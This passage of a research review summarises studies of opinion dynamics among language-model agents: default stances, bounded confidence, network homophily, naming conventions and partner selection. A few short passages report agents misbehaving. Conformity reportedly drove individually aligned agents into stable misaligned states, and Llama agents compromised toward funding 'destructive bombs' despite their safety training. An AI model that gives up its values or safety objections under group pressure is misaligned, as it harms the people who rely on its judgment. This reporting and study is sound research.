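Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, recorded how language-model agents responded to speakers at every position on a seven-point scale. Each simulation had 140 agents, all running either Mistral-7B Instruct or Llama-3-8B, two small models from 2023 and 2024. The agents debated the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every part.

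Each agent had an opinion from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree) on the statement that the ship is the same. In each interaction, one agent (the speaker) argued for its view, and another (the listener) accepted, rejected or ignored it. A listener that accepted moved one point toward the speaker's opinion. The researchers calculated an acceptance rate for every combination of listener and speaker opinions.

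When opinions were evenly spread at the start, Mistral agents often accepted speakers who agreed with the statement and rarely accepted those who disagreed, whatever the agent's own position. In a bounded-confidence model with a bound of two points, an agent at 0 would accept a speaker at 1 and ignore one at 6, but Mistral agents tended to accept the speaker at 6 and ignore the one at 1. Llama agents accepted most speakers at high rates. Llama agents that agreed with the statement were somewhat more likely to accept speakers who also agreed, but in some cases they always accepted speakers who strongly disagreed.

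"Disagreement" here means disagreement with the statement under discussion, not with the listener. When the researchers changed the statement to say that the ship is different, acceptance rates stayed much the same, so agents now favoured speakers who agreed with the new statement. This reversed the position they favoured on the ship, so the wording of the question seems to have mattered more than any settled view. The published version of the study, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (2025), concludes that the agents showed "neither bounded confidence nor indiscriminate agreement".

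Acceptance also depended on the initial mix of opinions, which would not happen under a rule based only on distance. When all agents started at one extreme or the other, Llama agents accepted disagreeing speakers between 28% and 98% of the time, depending on the positions involved. When 101 agents started by strongly disagreeing that the ship is different, Llama agents almost never accepted speakers who agreed.

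Speakers often repeated themselves, so the rates may reflect responses to only a few arguments. When Mistral agents started at the extremes, only about 22% of the speakers' sentences were unique. Each move was also fixed at one point, so the tables show how often listeners moved but not how far they would have moved given a choice.

### Responses to other agents' values

In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) studied 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, a standard psychological questionnaire. For each value they wrote ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour, and a language model scored every answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it endorsed the value. One agent, the listener, answered after reading the answers of five others. The researchers used optimized prompts to push some of those five toward fully endorsing or fully rejecting the value.

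They found an approximately linear relationship between the listener's score y and the average score x̄ of the five agents it read:

y = βx̄ + c

The slope β measures how strongly the listener responds, and c is a constant. Averaged over all 56 values, the slope was 0.61 for Gemma3-27B, 0.56 for Qwen3-8B, 0.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B. So if the average score of the five agents rises by 4 points, the Gemma listener's score rises by about 2.4 points and the Llama listener's by about 1.3. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

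The slopes also differed between values. With Qwen3-8B, they were low for true friendship and self-discipline, and high for detachment and preserving one's public image. Of Schwartz's four broad groups of values, the one concerned with the welfare of others had the lowest average slope, at 0.45. A prompt that described the listener as open-minded generally raised the slope, but by amounts that varied widely between values.

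Varied answers had more influence than similar ones, even when their average score was about the same. Liu and colleagues tested this only with Qwen3-8B. If the result also holds for retrieved notes, an agent may change its view less after reading five near-copies of one note than after reading five notes that reach the same conclusion in different ways. Removing near-copies from a store could then increase the influence of the notes that remain.

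A linear response shows no sign of a confidence bound. A listener with a bound would follow the other agents as they moved away from its position, then stop responding once they passed the bound, so the response line would bend or break. If the listener ignored every extreme answer, the slope of its response would be close to zero on any value where its position was far from both extremes.

However, Liu and colleagues did not design the experiment to find a bound, and their averages could hide one. Suppose the five agents score 2, 2, 5, 8 and 8 in one test and 5 each in another, so that both sets average 5. A listener at 5 with a bound of 2 would ignore four of the agents in the first test and none in the second, yet it would stay at 5 both times. Averaging over ten questions creates a similar problem. A listener that copies the others on six questions and ignores them on four has a slope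 of 0.6, even though it never moves partway on any question. The researchers also did not assign the listener different starting positions, so they could not change its distance from the other agents without changing what those agents said.

The study also examined how a disturbance spreads through a network in which five agents in each layer read the answers of the layer before. The researchers disturbed only the first layer and compared three values, with slopes of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28. The disturbance persisted across layers for the value with the highest slope and died out within the first few layers for the value with the lowest. If each layer multiplied the disturbance by the slope, 94%, 21% and 2% of it would remain after three layers for the three values, respectively. In other networks, including chains, trees and stars, a disturbed agent had more effect if its influence could reach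 more of the agents that produced the final answers.

A slope below 1 also means that something besides the other agents affects the listener's answer. For example, if the slope is 0.6 and the constant is 3.2, a chain of such agents always drifts toward a score of 8, because 0.6 × 8 + 3.2 = 8. A final score of 8 would depend more on the model than on what the first agents believed.

### Separating influence from the default stance

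Default stances make it hard to measure how agents respond to distant views. Suppose an agent at −2, on a scale from −2 to 2, has a default stance of 1.5 and hears another agent at 2. If it moves a fifth of the way toward each stance, it rises by 0.8 because of the other agent and by 0.7 because of its default, ending at −0.5. An observer who ignored the default would attribute the whole rise of 1.5 to the other agent, overestimating that agent's influence by almost a factor of two. The problem is worst for agents at the extremes, since the most distant views and the default usually lie in the same direction.

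Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, developed a way to separate these effects. Two agents running the same model spent five rounds discussing one of twelve statements, on subjects ranging from climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. The researchers gave each agent one of five starting opinions and ran 25 discussions for every combination. After every round they asked each agent for its opinion, then left the question out of its later context.

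They modelled the average change in an agent's opinion as a sum of four pulls:

- toward the other agent's current opinion
- toward the model's default stance on the topic
- toward agreeing with whatever statement the researchers presented
- toward the first speaker's opening position, for the second speaker only

Each pull grows in proportion to distance and weakens over the rounds. The researchers also asked about the opposite of each statement to distinguish a default stance from a tendency to agree. An agent that scores 1 on "Vaccinations are necessary" and −1 on "Vaccinations are not necessary" has a consistent view, while one that scores 1 on both tends to agree with any statement.

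The six models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, a version of Mixtral with less alignment training, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-4.1-fast without reasoning. In every model except Grok, the two agents' opinions moved closer, and most of the change came in the first round. Takács and colleagues similarly found that people's second shifts were much smaller than their first. The HK and DW models don't include this decline, because they give a view the same weight however often the agents have met.

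The default stance explained more of the changes than any other single factor in all six models, and the other agent's opinion came second in most. In GPT-4o-mini and Grok, the two most capable models, the other agent tended to have more influence than the default stance. But these two models moved least overall, so the result partly reflects weak defaults rather than strong influence. Brockers and colleagues caution that the models differ in many ways besides capability, and that larger models and reasoning models may behave differently.

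The study does not test for a confidence bound, since its formula assumes that the other agent's pull keeps growing with distance. The researchers suggest adding a bound in future work. They found some support for the idea that uncertain agents are easier to influence, which Weisbuch and his co-authors had used to interpret the bound. When a model spread its probability over several possible answers, its next shift tended to vary more, with correlations ranging from 0.38 for Llama to 0.95 for Qwen. This does not show that uncertain models have wider bounds, because a model whose shifts vary more does not necessarily respond to more distant views.

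Developers can also change the default stance. Brockers and colleagues trained five versions of Mixtral, one for each level of agreement, each on 725 climate messages from Telegram. Each version then tended to return to a position closer to the opinion in its training messages.

### Eight models fitted to thirty agents

In June 2026, Probine and colleagues asked which mechanisms from the mathematical models explain how larger groups of agents change their opinions. Each simulation had 30 agents, all running Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B or Gemma-3-4B. The agents discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control. The researchers assigned starting opinions and connected the agents through randomly generated networks. Before writing each post, an agent read a reminder of its assigned stance and up to ten posts drawn at random from its neighbours.

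The most complete of the eight fitted models combines four influences:

xᵢ(t+1) = s · xᵢ(t) + n · (average of the neighbours' opinions) + a · xᵢ(0) + λ · b

Opinions run from −1 to 1. The weights, which add up to 1, are s for the agent's current opinion, n for its neighbours' opinions, a for its starting opinion and λ for a default stance b shared by all agents. The average can also give more weight to similar neighbours, through the exp(−γd) curve described earlier. With γ = 1.4, a neighbour 0.5 away has about half the influence of one that fully agrees.

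Four of the eight models leave out the default stance. One is DeGroot's averaging, another adds a pull toward the starting opinion, and the other two are these same models with similarity weighting added. The remaining four include the default stance, and two of those leave out the neighbours. For each combination of language model and topic, the researchers estimated the weights from 24 runs and tested the predictions on 8 others.

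Adding the default stance reduced the accumulated error in the population's average opinion by 81% to 88% for Llama and 56% to 66% for Qwen. Gemma was in between, except on climate change, where the error rose slightly because the simpler models already fitted well. Adding a pull toward the starting opinion made almost no difference. Similarity weighting changed the error by at most a few percent, and had no measurable effect once the model included a default stance.

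The fitted weights show how little the neighbours mattered:

| Language model | Topic | Weight of neighbours (n) | Weight of default stance (λ) | Default stance (b) | Similarity strength (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Climate | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 | Gun control | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 | Vaccines | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | Climate | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0 |
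| Llama 3.1 | Gun control | 0.004 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | Vaccines | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 75 |
| Qwen 3 | Climate | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 | Gun control | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3 | Vaccines | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 2.7 |

In all nine cases the default stance has more weight than the neighbours. For several combinations of model and topic, a formula that left out the neighbours gave the best predictions. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) also found that the opinion that groups of agents settled on depended strongly on the topic and the model's biases, and very little on the agents' starting opinions.

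The value of 75 for Llama on vaccines is not strong evidence of selective influence, even though it would nearly eliminate the influence of a neighbour only 0.1 away. It was also the highest value that the researchers tried. These agents respond too little to any neighbours for the data to show whether they ignore distant ones. Llama's neighbours have a total weight of only 0.036 on this topic. Suppose half of them share an agent's opinion and the other half are 0.8 away. Ignoring the distant half changes the agent's next opinion by 0.036 × 0.4, or about 0.014. In a separate test with Llama on climate change, the typical error in predicting an agent's next opinion was about ten times as large.

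The default stance may not represent a view the language model learned in training. All nine values are positive, so a general tendency to agree with the statement could have contributed. Probine and colleagues warn that the default stance may also reflect the prompts or the method for scoring posts. They reminded the agents of their assigned stance before every post, and a different procedure might have produced different weights.

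An earlier study, *Sense and sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and co-authors, 2024), was more favourable to bounded confidence. According to Probine and colleagues, it found that HK describes single steps of networked language models well. The two results don't necessarily conflict. If an agent gives its default stance a weight of 0.2 and that stance is 0.3 away, the agent moves only 0.06 towards it in one step, which is easy to miss among random changes. Over ten steps, it moves 89% of the way. A model can therefore predict single steps well while leaving out the default stance that determines the outcome of the whole run.

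HK with a wide bound is just averaging, so a good fit alone does not show that the bound matters. HK also models selective influence with a sharp cutoff, whereas the curve that Probine and colleagues used falls steadily from a distance of zero. A curve steep enough to remove nearly all of a neighbour's influence at 0.6 would also greatly reduce it at 0.3. Their results therefore do not directly test a sharp cutoff. A fair comparison would fit both rules to the same runs, with and without a default stance.

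### What the fitted weights imply for separate groups

The fitted formula implies that two groups that never hear each other would still move closer together if they ran on the same language model. Suppose the members of each group already agree with one another and the default stance has a weight of 0.2. Hearing their neighbours then doesn't change their opinions, so each group's opinion moves a fifth of the way toward the shared default in every step, and the gap between the groups shrinks by a fifth.

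If the groups start at −0.1 and 0.5 and the default is 0.6, they reach about 0.525 and 0.589 after ten steps. The gap falls from 0.6 to about 0.06 although neither group reads anything from the other, so even a perfect filter would not preserve their difference for long. The groups are following the truth-seeking rule from earlier, with the default stance in place of the truth.

A lasting pull toward the starting opinion would preserve a share a/(a + λ) of the gap in the long run, where a is the weight of the starting opinion and λ is the weight of the default. If a is 0.04, about the highest that Probine and colleagues found, and λ is 0.2, a sixth of the gap remains, or 0.1 in this example. If a stronger persona raised a to 0.2, half the gap would remain, and the persona rather than the filter would be keeping the groups apart.

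These figures are calculated from the fitted formula, not observed in separated groups. The formula may also be less reliable for gaps than for averages. Adding a default stance greatly improved predictions of the population's average opinion but hardly changed the error in predicting the spread of opinions. Agents may therefore keep more of their differences than the calculation implies.

Groups of agents that run on different language models can keep different opinions as long as the models' default stances differ. On gun control, the fitted defaults are 0.85 for Llama and 0.40 for Gemma, so two isolated groups would settle about 0.45 apart. On vaccines, they would settle only 0.03 apart, so whether a mixed population divides could depend on the topic.

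Contact would narrow such a gap but not close it. Suppose two groups have defaults 0.45 apart, and each agent repeatedly updates its opinion to a weighted average of its current opinion (weight 0.65), the average opinion of the whole population (0.15) and its default (0.2). The gap between the groups' opinions then settles at 0.2 × 0.45 / 0.35, or about 0.26, even though everyone hears everyone else. Two versions of one language model with different additional training could divide in the same way.

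## Experiments in which the experimenter fixes who hears whom

Experimenters can also decide in advance who exchanges messages with whom, so that agents cannot avoid disagreement. If such a population divides, the cause cannot be agents or software choosing like-minded sources.

### Early results and later tests

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which GPT-3.5 played ten people with different backgrounds. Their opinions started evenly spread from −2 (strongly negative) to 2 (strongly positive). At each of 100 steps, one randomly chosen agent wrote a tweet, and another read it and reacted. A second language model turned the reaction into a score. All 15 topics, such as whether global warming is real, had an accepted answer, and the researchers tested a true and a false claim about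 each.

The agents mostly moved toward the accepted answer. With a full record of their past exchanges in the prompt, they ended at an average of −1.33 on false claims and 0.52 on true ones. The standard deviation of their opinions fell from 1.49 to 0.60 on false claims and 0.66 on true ones. The averages fit a shift of about 0.9 toward the accepted answer plus a shift of about 0.4 toward rejecting any claim, true or false. If accuracy were the only influence, the two averages would be equal in size and opposite in sign.

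Chuang and his co-authors then told the agents to believe only information that supported their beliefs and to dismiss everything else. The final standard deviation was now 1.24 for false claims and 1.52 for true ones. They call this fragmentation, but 1.52 is almost the starting value, so the prompt may only have stopped opinions from converging. A standard deviation also cannot show whether opinions formed clusters. The instruction is close to a verbal confidence bound, so the result shows that GPT-3.5 could follow such a rule but not whether it would adopt one unprompted.

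*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) later found the same contrast in five other models, including versions of Claude and DeepSeek, using populations made up of two communities that started far apart. By default, the gap between the communities shrank to between 38% and 55% of its original size. With confirmation-bias prompts, it hardly changed. When an agent with strong opinions faced a hostile neighbour, all five models moved toward the neighbour or stayed put. Claude agents kept a spread of 6.9 in a sparse ring network, but only 0.2 when every agent could hear every other.

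*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that agents from some model families moved outside the range of the group's initial positions, which averaging alone cannot produce. The paper attributes this to a hidden anchor, much like a default stance, that differs from the agent's initial opinion.

### Ten thousand communities

A much larger study, *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, August 2026), simulated more than 10,000 communities, nearly all of them with 32 agents running one of four models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B or Llama-3.1-8B. Some communities answered competition mathematics problems with two possible answers. Others agreed or disagreed with political statements, such as the claim that mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy. Agents responding to political statements had personas based on profiles of real survey participants,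 while each agent doing mathematics instead saw a worked solution to a different problem.

In each of eight rounds, every agent sent its neighbours a short message with its answer and one reason, read their messages and answered again. The researchers asked for each answer five times and averaged the results, so an opinion could take one of six values from −1 to 1. Every prompt repeated the agent's persona and included only the latest messages from its neighbours, without the agent's own earlier answers.

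The researchers also labelled every link as friendly or unfriendly. Each agent read messages from friendly links under a heading that described the senders as sources it tends to agree with, and messages from unfriendly links under the opposite heading. On the random networks, the researchers assigned the labels at random, so an unfriendly sender could hold the same opinion as the receiver.

El and his co-authors describe each community by its net opinion n, the average of the agents' opinions, and its conviction c, the average of their squares. If 16 agents are at 1 and 16 at −1, n = 0 and c = 1, which they call polarization. If 16 are at 0.2 and 16 at −0.2, n is still 0 but c is only 0.04, which they call indifference. In consensus, both c and the absolute value of n are high.

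Indifference was most common in the early rounds and then declined, while consensus rose steadily. The study doesn't show how common each outcome is overall, because the researchers chose the cut-offs so that each outcome covers about a third of the observations.

The cut-offs also differ between models, and the labels "consensus" and "polarized" do not match the usual count of clusters. For Gemma on mathematics, a community counts as a consensus only if |n| exceeds 0.994, so a community with 31 agents at 1 and one at 0.6 (n = 0.9875) counts as polarized. For GPT-4o-mini on politics, the cut-off is 0.375, so a community with 23 agents at 1 and nine at −1 counts as a consensus.

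A second classification avoids this problem by using the same cut-off of 0.2 for every model. By this measure, a clear initial majority dissolved or gave way to the opposite majority in 11–12% of communities with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen. Chance played a large part, since repeated runs with the same personas, question and network often ended in different categories. Occasionally the network determined the outcome. On one question, all four runs on a random network kept their initial majority, while all four on a square grid switched to the opposite side.

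These figures cover only contested questions. El and his co-authors first asked each agent every candidate question eight times and kept the questions with the most varied answers, because interaction can change little if a model always answers the same way.

### A model borrowed from magnetism

To explain the changes, the researchers adapted the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet align. Each agent's opinion is reduced to its sign, +1 or −1. In a form equivalent to theirs, the probability that an agent answers +1 in the next round is

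P(+1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)), with h = F · f + U · u + g

Here f is the sum of the opinions of the agent's friendly neighbours, u is the same sum for its unfriendly neighbours, and g is its predisposition, which depends on its persona and the question. The weights F and U measure the influence of each kind of tie. A tie with a positive weight is attractive, meaning that the agent tends to adopt the neighbour's answer. A tie with a negative weight is repulsive, so the agent tends to choose the opposite answer. These are the fitted weights:

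| Language model | Friendly ties, politics | Unfriendly ties, politics | Friendly ties, mathematics | Unfriendly ties, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.00 | −0.47 | 3.03 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.99 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.76 | −0.01 | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.34 | 0.32 | 1.94 | 0.36 |

Suppose a Llama agent has no predisposition and only one neighbour, who agrees with a political statement. The formula gives a 91% probability that the agent also agrees if the tie is friendly, and 58% if it is unfriendly. For GPT-4o-mini, the probabilities are 95% and 38%. Only GPT-4o-mini, and only on politics, clearly moved away from unfriendly neighbours. In most other cases, agents still moved toward neighbours they supposedly tend to disagree with, but much less than toward friendly ones, so labels alone can make influence selective.

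El and his co-authors conclude that social pressure favours consensus because unfriendly ties are too weak to keep two camps apart. This makes sense when ties are labelled friendly or unfriendly at random, since an agent then often has friendly neighbours in both camps. But the same weights could preserve a division if the labels followed opinions. Suppose a Llama agent with no predisposition has three neighbours in its own camp and three in the other. If all six ties are friendly, the two sides cancel out and the agent is equally likely to give either answer next. If the three ties to the other camp are unfriendly, h = 3 × 2.34 − 3 × 0.32 = 6.06, and the agent keeps its answer with a probability of 99.8%, even though it still hears both camps equally. Nobody has tested this calculation on labels arranged this way, but it suggests that marking notes by camp could divide agents even if the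 retrieval software shows them everything.

The researchers also varied the randomness in the fitted model by dividing h by a number they call the social temperature. Agents answer almost at random at high temperatures, which leaves the community undecided, and settle into firm positions at low ones. Every fitted community was below the transition between these two states, so indecision was unstable. Once a few neighbours agree, they draw in others, which makes each of them less likely to change back. Social ties and predispositions then determine whether the community reaches consensus or divides, and the researchers note that strong opposing predispositions could sustain a division.

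### How well the model predicts

Most agents keep their answer from one round to the next, so a rule that predicts no change is often right. El and his co-authors therefore averaged accuracy over four groups: agents that switched to +1, switched to −1, stayed at +1 and stayed at −1. Predicting no change then scores 50% for a single round. The model with separate weights for friendly and unfriendly ties scored between 75% and 86%.

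Predicting a whole run from the initial answers is harder. This table gives the accuracy, in percent, for political questions and random networks that the researchers had not used for fitting:

| Prediction based on | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma-3n-E4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change from the initial answer | 64.0 | 59.3 | 65.1 | 61.7 |
| Persona and question only | 48.9 | 59.6 | 47.5 | 45.6 |
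| The same, plus the community's average opinion | 57.2 | 65.8 | 65.5 | 57.4 |
| Friendly and unfriendly ties equally strong but opposite | 67.1 | 59.9 | 54.4 | 47.8 |
| Separate weights for the two kinds of tie | 77.2 | 66.8 | 69.2 | 69.5 |

Separate weights always help, but for Gemma they improve on predictions from the community's average opinion by only one percentage point. Simpler rules sometimes do better over a whole run when measured by plain accuracy, which counts every case equally. For Qwen on politics, predicting that nobody changes their opinion is right 74.8% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the model with separate weights.

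The comparison includes no bounded-confidence model. When opinions can only be +1 or −1, every disagreement is the same size, so a confidence bound would admit either all opposing views or none. The researchers recorded opinions on a six-step scale, which would allow a cruder test of a confidence bound than a continuous scale would, but their model uses only the sign of each opinion. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly objects that two-valued variables cannot represent rich patterns of opinion.

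In a further test with stronger models from 2026, El and his co-authors gave 32 personas to GPT-5.6 Sol and the same 32 to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and connected all 64 agents in one network. With separate weights, the model predicted 82% of single-round changes on politics and 80% on mathematics, by the same balanced measure, so it also works for mixed populations of newer models. They do not report the fitted weights for this test, so it is unclear whether unfriendly ties attract or repel these agents.

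### Networks with controlled homophily

A network can limit contact between groups without cutting it off. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) uses networks of 100 agents in which a parameter h sets how strongly agents prefer links to their own group. At h = 0 they link only to the other group, at 0.5 they have no preference, and at 1 they link only to their own. At h = 0.75, an agent choosing between two equally well-connected agents, one from each group, is three times as likely to pick the one from its own.

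The agents ran on small models, either Llama 3.2 3B or Gemma 3 4B, and debated whether the Ship of Theseus remains the same ship. One group started at "strongly disagree" and the other at "strongly agree" on a seven-point scale. In each of 100 rounds, every agent heard an argument from a randomly chosen neighbour. The rules required the agent to move one point toward the neighbour if it accepted the argument and one point away if it rejected it, so movement away from opposing views was built into the experiment rather than a finding.

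With two groups of 50, Llama agents drifted toward agreeing with the statement at every h up to 0.75. The shift took about 20 rounds when most links crossed between the groups, and was slower and more variable when fewer did. At h = 1, they still held several different opinions at the end. Gemma agents stayed split in half in every network.

The result at h = 1 is puzzling because, under the published rule, two agents who already hold the same opinion do not change, so two uniform groups with no links between them could never move. Either a few links crossed between the groups, perhaps left over from the small network that the larger one grew from, or the software did not follow the published rule exactly. This condition may therefore not show what happens under complete separation.

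The researchers also made the agreeing group a minority of 10 agents against 90. Llama populations still shifted toward agreement at h = 0, but not at higher values. A tendency to agree may explain this shift, but the network structure could also contribute. At h = 0, the 90 agents can link only to the 10, so at first they hear only the minority's view, and each minority agent has many more listeners than a majority agent.

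Telling each listener how opinions were distributed among its neighbours changed the results. Gemma agents changed their opinions, mostly toward agreement when many links crossed between the groups, but the even split still survived at h = 1. Llama populations moved to "agree" from a minority of 10 even at h = 0.75. This is better evidence of a drift toward agreement than the result at h = 0, because the minority's network position no longer gives it such an advantage. Agents of both models usually followed a speaker if most of their neighbours were on that speaker's side.

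The study covers only one statement and one network for each value of h, so peculiarities of either could affect the results. The earlier *Bots of a feather* (Failla and Rossetti, 2025) compared networks with different local mixing patterns. Agents converged faster when most links joined dissimilar agents than when links were formed regardless of similarity. When links mostly joined similar agents in some parts of the network and dissimilar agents in others, convergence was slower or did not occur. A network's average homophily may therefore hide isolated pockets that affect the outcome.

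### Group size and conventions

Group size can change the outcome even when everyone can meet everyone. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a naming game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The researchers recorded how likely Qwen QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were to choose each word for every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate large populations with less compute.

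Interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes created one where they had none. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". For the pair "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies, but populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

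Larger populations were more predictable. Above a critical size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". If small groups choose one word 70% of the time, two isolated groups will end up with different words by chance in 42% of cases (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Two isolated groups of the same model above the critical size would choose the same word. Nearly all populations agreed internally, though large Llama populations did not for two of the eleven word pairs.

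Choosing a convention differs from holding a value. In the naming game, agents gain by matching their partner, and neither word is better in itself. An agent that refuses to deceive users has a reason to keep refusing even if every other agent deceives them, and it may lose something by giving in. Flint and colleagues similarly note that their measure of bias does not directly correspond to misalignment with human values. Their results show that testing one agent may not predict what a group will do, but they cannot show that agents would give up a value as easily as they switch words.

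Conformity may still affect values. In an August 2026 ScienceAlert article, *1000 ai agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, the researcher Giordano De Marzo describes newer work in which conformity alone led individually aligned agents into stable misaligned states, and restoring the original conditions did not simply reverse the change.

### How the designs differ

These studies may disagree partly because the researchers asked for opinions in different ways and kept different information in the prompt. The table gives the average number of updates per agent, except for El and Cau, where every agent gets the same number of turns as a listener.

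| Study | Possible answers | Past shown to the agent | Persona in the prompt | Updates per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Free text, scored on five points | Full record or summary | Yes | 10 |
| Cisneros-Velarde | Free text or three options | None or past opinions | No | 10 |
| El and colleagues | Two options, asked five times | None | Yes | 8 |
| Cau and colleagues, 2026 | Accept, reject or ignore, on a seven-point scale | Current opinion only | No | 100 |
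| Flint and colleagues | Two words | Last five encounters | No | Up to 2,000 |

*On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024) shows the effect of the answer format most clearly. Eighteen agents running on Llama 3 70B or Mistral 7B discussed whether an item should get full, partial or no funding. When they had to choose one of the three options, they usually agreed on partial funding. When they could answer freely, their opinions stayed more varied. Opposing agents can compromise on a middle option, which a yes-or-no question does not offer.

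Showing agents their past opinions made them more consistent. In one free-answer test with a neutral item, half of the Llama agents started in favour of full funding and half in favour of none. The share that ended in favour of partial funding was 82% when agents had no record of their past opinions and 62% when they had one, with more agents remaining at each extreme. Agents in El's study had no record of their previous answers, which may have made it easier for them to change sides.

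The tendency to compromise can also override an ethical objection. Starting from the same split in opinion, 35% of Llama agents with no record of their past opinions still ended up favouring partial funding for "destructive bombs", although the share varied widely between runs. Cisneros-Velarde attributes this to a conflict between the model's safety training and its tendency to seek a middle ground.

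Repeating a persona in every prompt pulls an agent back toward its starting opinion each round, which is the opposite of the effect of removing the record of its past answers. In El's study, persona and question alone predicted answers poorly for three of the four models, but the predictions used only three numbers to represent each persona. A fuller description might have predicted the answers better.

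### Lasting division or a shared default

Gemma 3 4B is the clearest case of a division persisting without filtering. Its agents stayed evenly split for 100 rounds even when every link connected agents from opposite groups. But the experimenters had created the division, and the agents preserved it by hardly responding to anyone. Agents with a confidence bound would still respond to nearby views, but this experiment gave them little chance to do so because every agent started at one extreme or the other.

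The communities in El's study that moved from weak opinions to firm opposition are a closer example of a split that arises through interaction, but differences in persona may still have determined which camp each agent joined. An experimenter could test this by swapping personas between the camps halfway through. If the agents' opinions change to match their new personas, the prompt was sustaining the division. If their opinions don't change, the messages are a more likely cause.

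Some populations end at opinions that averaging would not produce, which is evidence that their agents share a default. Llama 3.2 agents that started as two equal groups at opposite extremes ended on the side of agreement, though equal influence between the groups should have brought them to the neutral point. Chuang's agents started with an average opinion of zero and moved toward the accepted answer. In El's study, the share of communities leaning right on politics rose from 75% to 96% with Gemma, from 52% to 67% with Qwen and from 30% to 37% with GPT-4o-mini, while Llama stayed near 53%. El's study balanced the statements so that a habit of agreeing would cancel out.

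A shared drift of this kind may not reflect a value. On El's mathematics problems, the two answer codes were correct equally often, yet the share of Llama communities favouring the answer coded +1 fell from 39% to 16%. Experimenters can detect a bias toward one label by swapping the answer labels, much as Brockers and colleagues reversed their statements to detect a tendency to agree.

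## Experiments in which agents or algorithms choose who hears whom

Experiments in which agents pick their own contacts, or software picks for them, come closest to similarity-based retrieval among AI agents. They can test the effects of this selection, which experiments on a network fixed in advance cannot. As noted earlier, though, researchers can attribute a split to the selection only if they also run the experiment without filtering.

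### A thousand agents choosing their partners

In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) let populations of 1,000 agents discuss a political issue and decide whom to keep talking to. Nature Communications published the study in October 2026, but the main runs in the preprint used GPT-3.5, a much older model. Each agent held one of five opinions, from left (−2) to right (2). 40% of the agents started as neutral, 20% at each moderate position and 10% at each extreme. The agents had no persona apart from this opinion, and each began with about four contacts.

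In each round, an agent first wrote a short message supporting its opinion. It then saw a contact's opinion and message and said whether it would enjoy talking further. If it said no, the software gave it a random new partner. The agent could then write a message to persuade its partner. Finally, it read the messages from its contacts, chose one of the five opinions again, and gave a reason.

Agents could only keep or drop their current partner and could not search the population for allies, so this filter is weaker than a retrieval system that ranks every note in a store.

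Over about 40 rounds, the share of neutral agents fell from 40% to 22.5% on party preference, 0.4% on gun control and 5.1% on an abortion ban. The agents who left the middle split into a left-leaning camp and a right-leaning camp.

Contacts within a camp rose by 157% to 383%, reaching 48.5% to 88.3% of all contacts. Part of this rise would occur even if contacts were random, because every agent that leaves the middle joins a camp. The share of random contacts that fall within a camp rises from 18% when each of the two camps holds 30% of agents (2 × 0.3²) to 50% when all agents are split equally between them.

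Contacts between the camps are better evidence. If agents in two equal camps met at random, they would meet opponents as often as allies. In these populations, only 7.4% to 10.2% of contacts were with opponents, compared with 54.8% to 82.2% with allies. When Piao and colleagues asked agents to describe one another, they rated their own camp more favourably and used words such as "rigid" and "opinionated" for opponents. The clustering was uneven. The median agent had 48.2% of its contacts within its own camp, and only 29.1% of agents had more than three quarters of their contacts there.

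### The same agents without selection

Piao and colleagues isolated the effect of partner selection with two comparison conditions. On a static network, agents could talk only to their initial contacts, and on a random network, they met random partners throughout. In both conditions, one camp came to hold about 75% of the agents, rather than the population splitting into two balanced camps.

Choosing partners therefore changed the outcome, apparently by protecting a camp that would otherwise have shrunk. Having few contacts did not have this effect alone, since agents on the static network also had few. But the comparison does not show that mixing leads to consensus, because a quarter of the agents stayed outside the majority.

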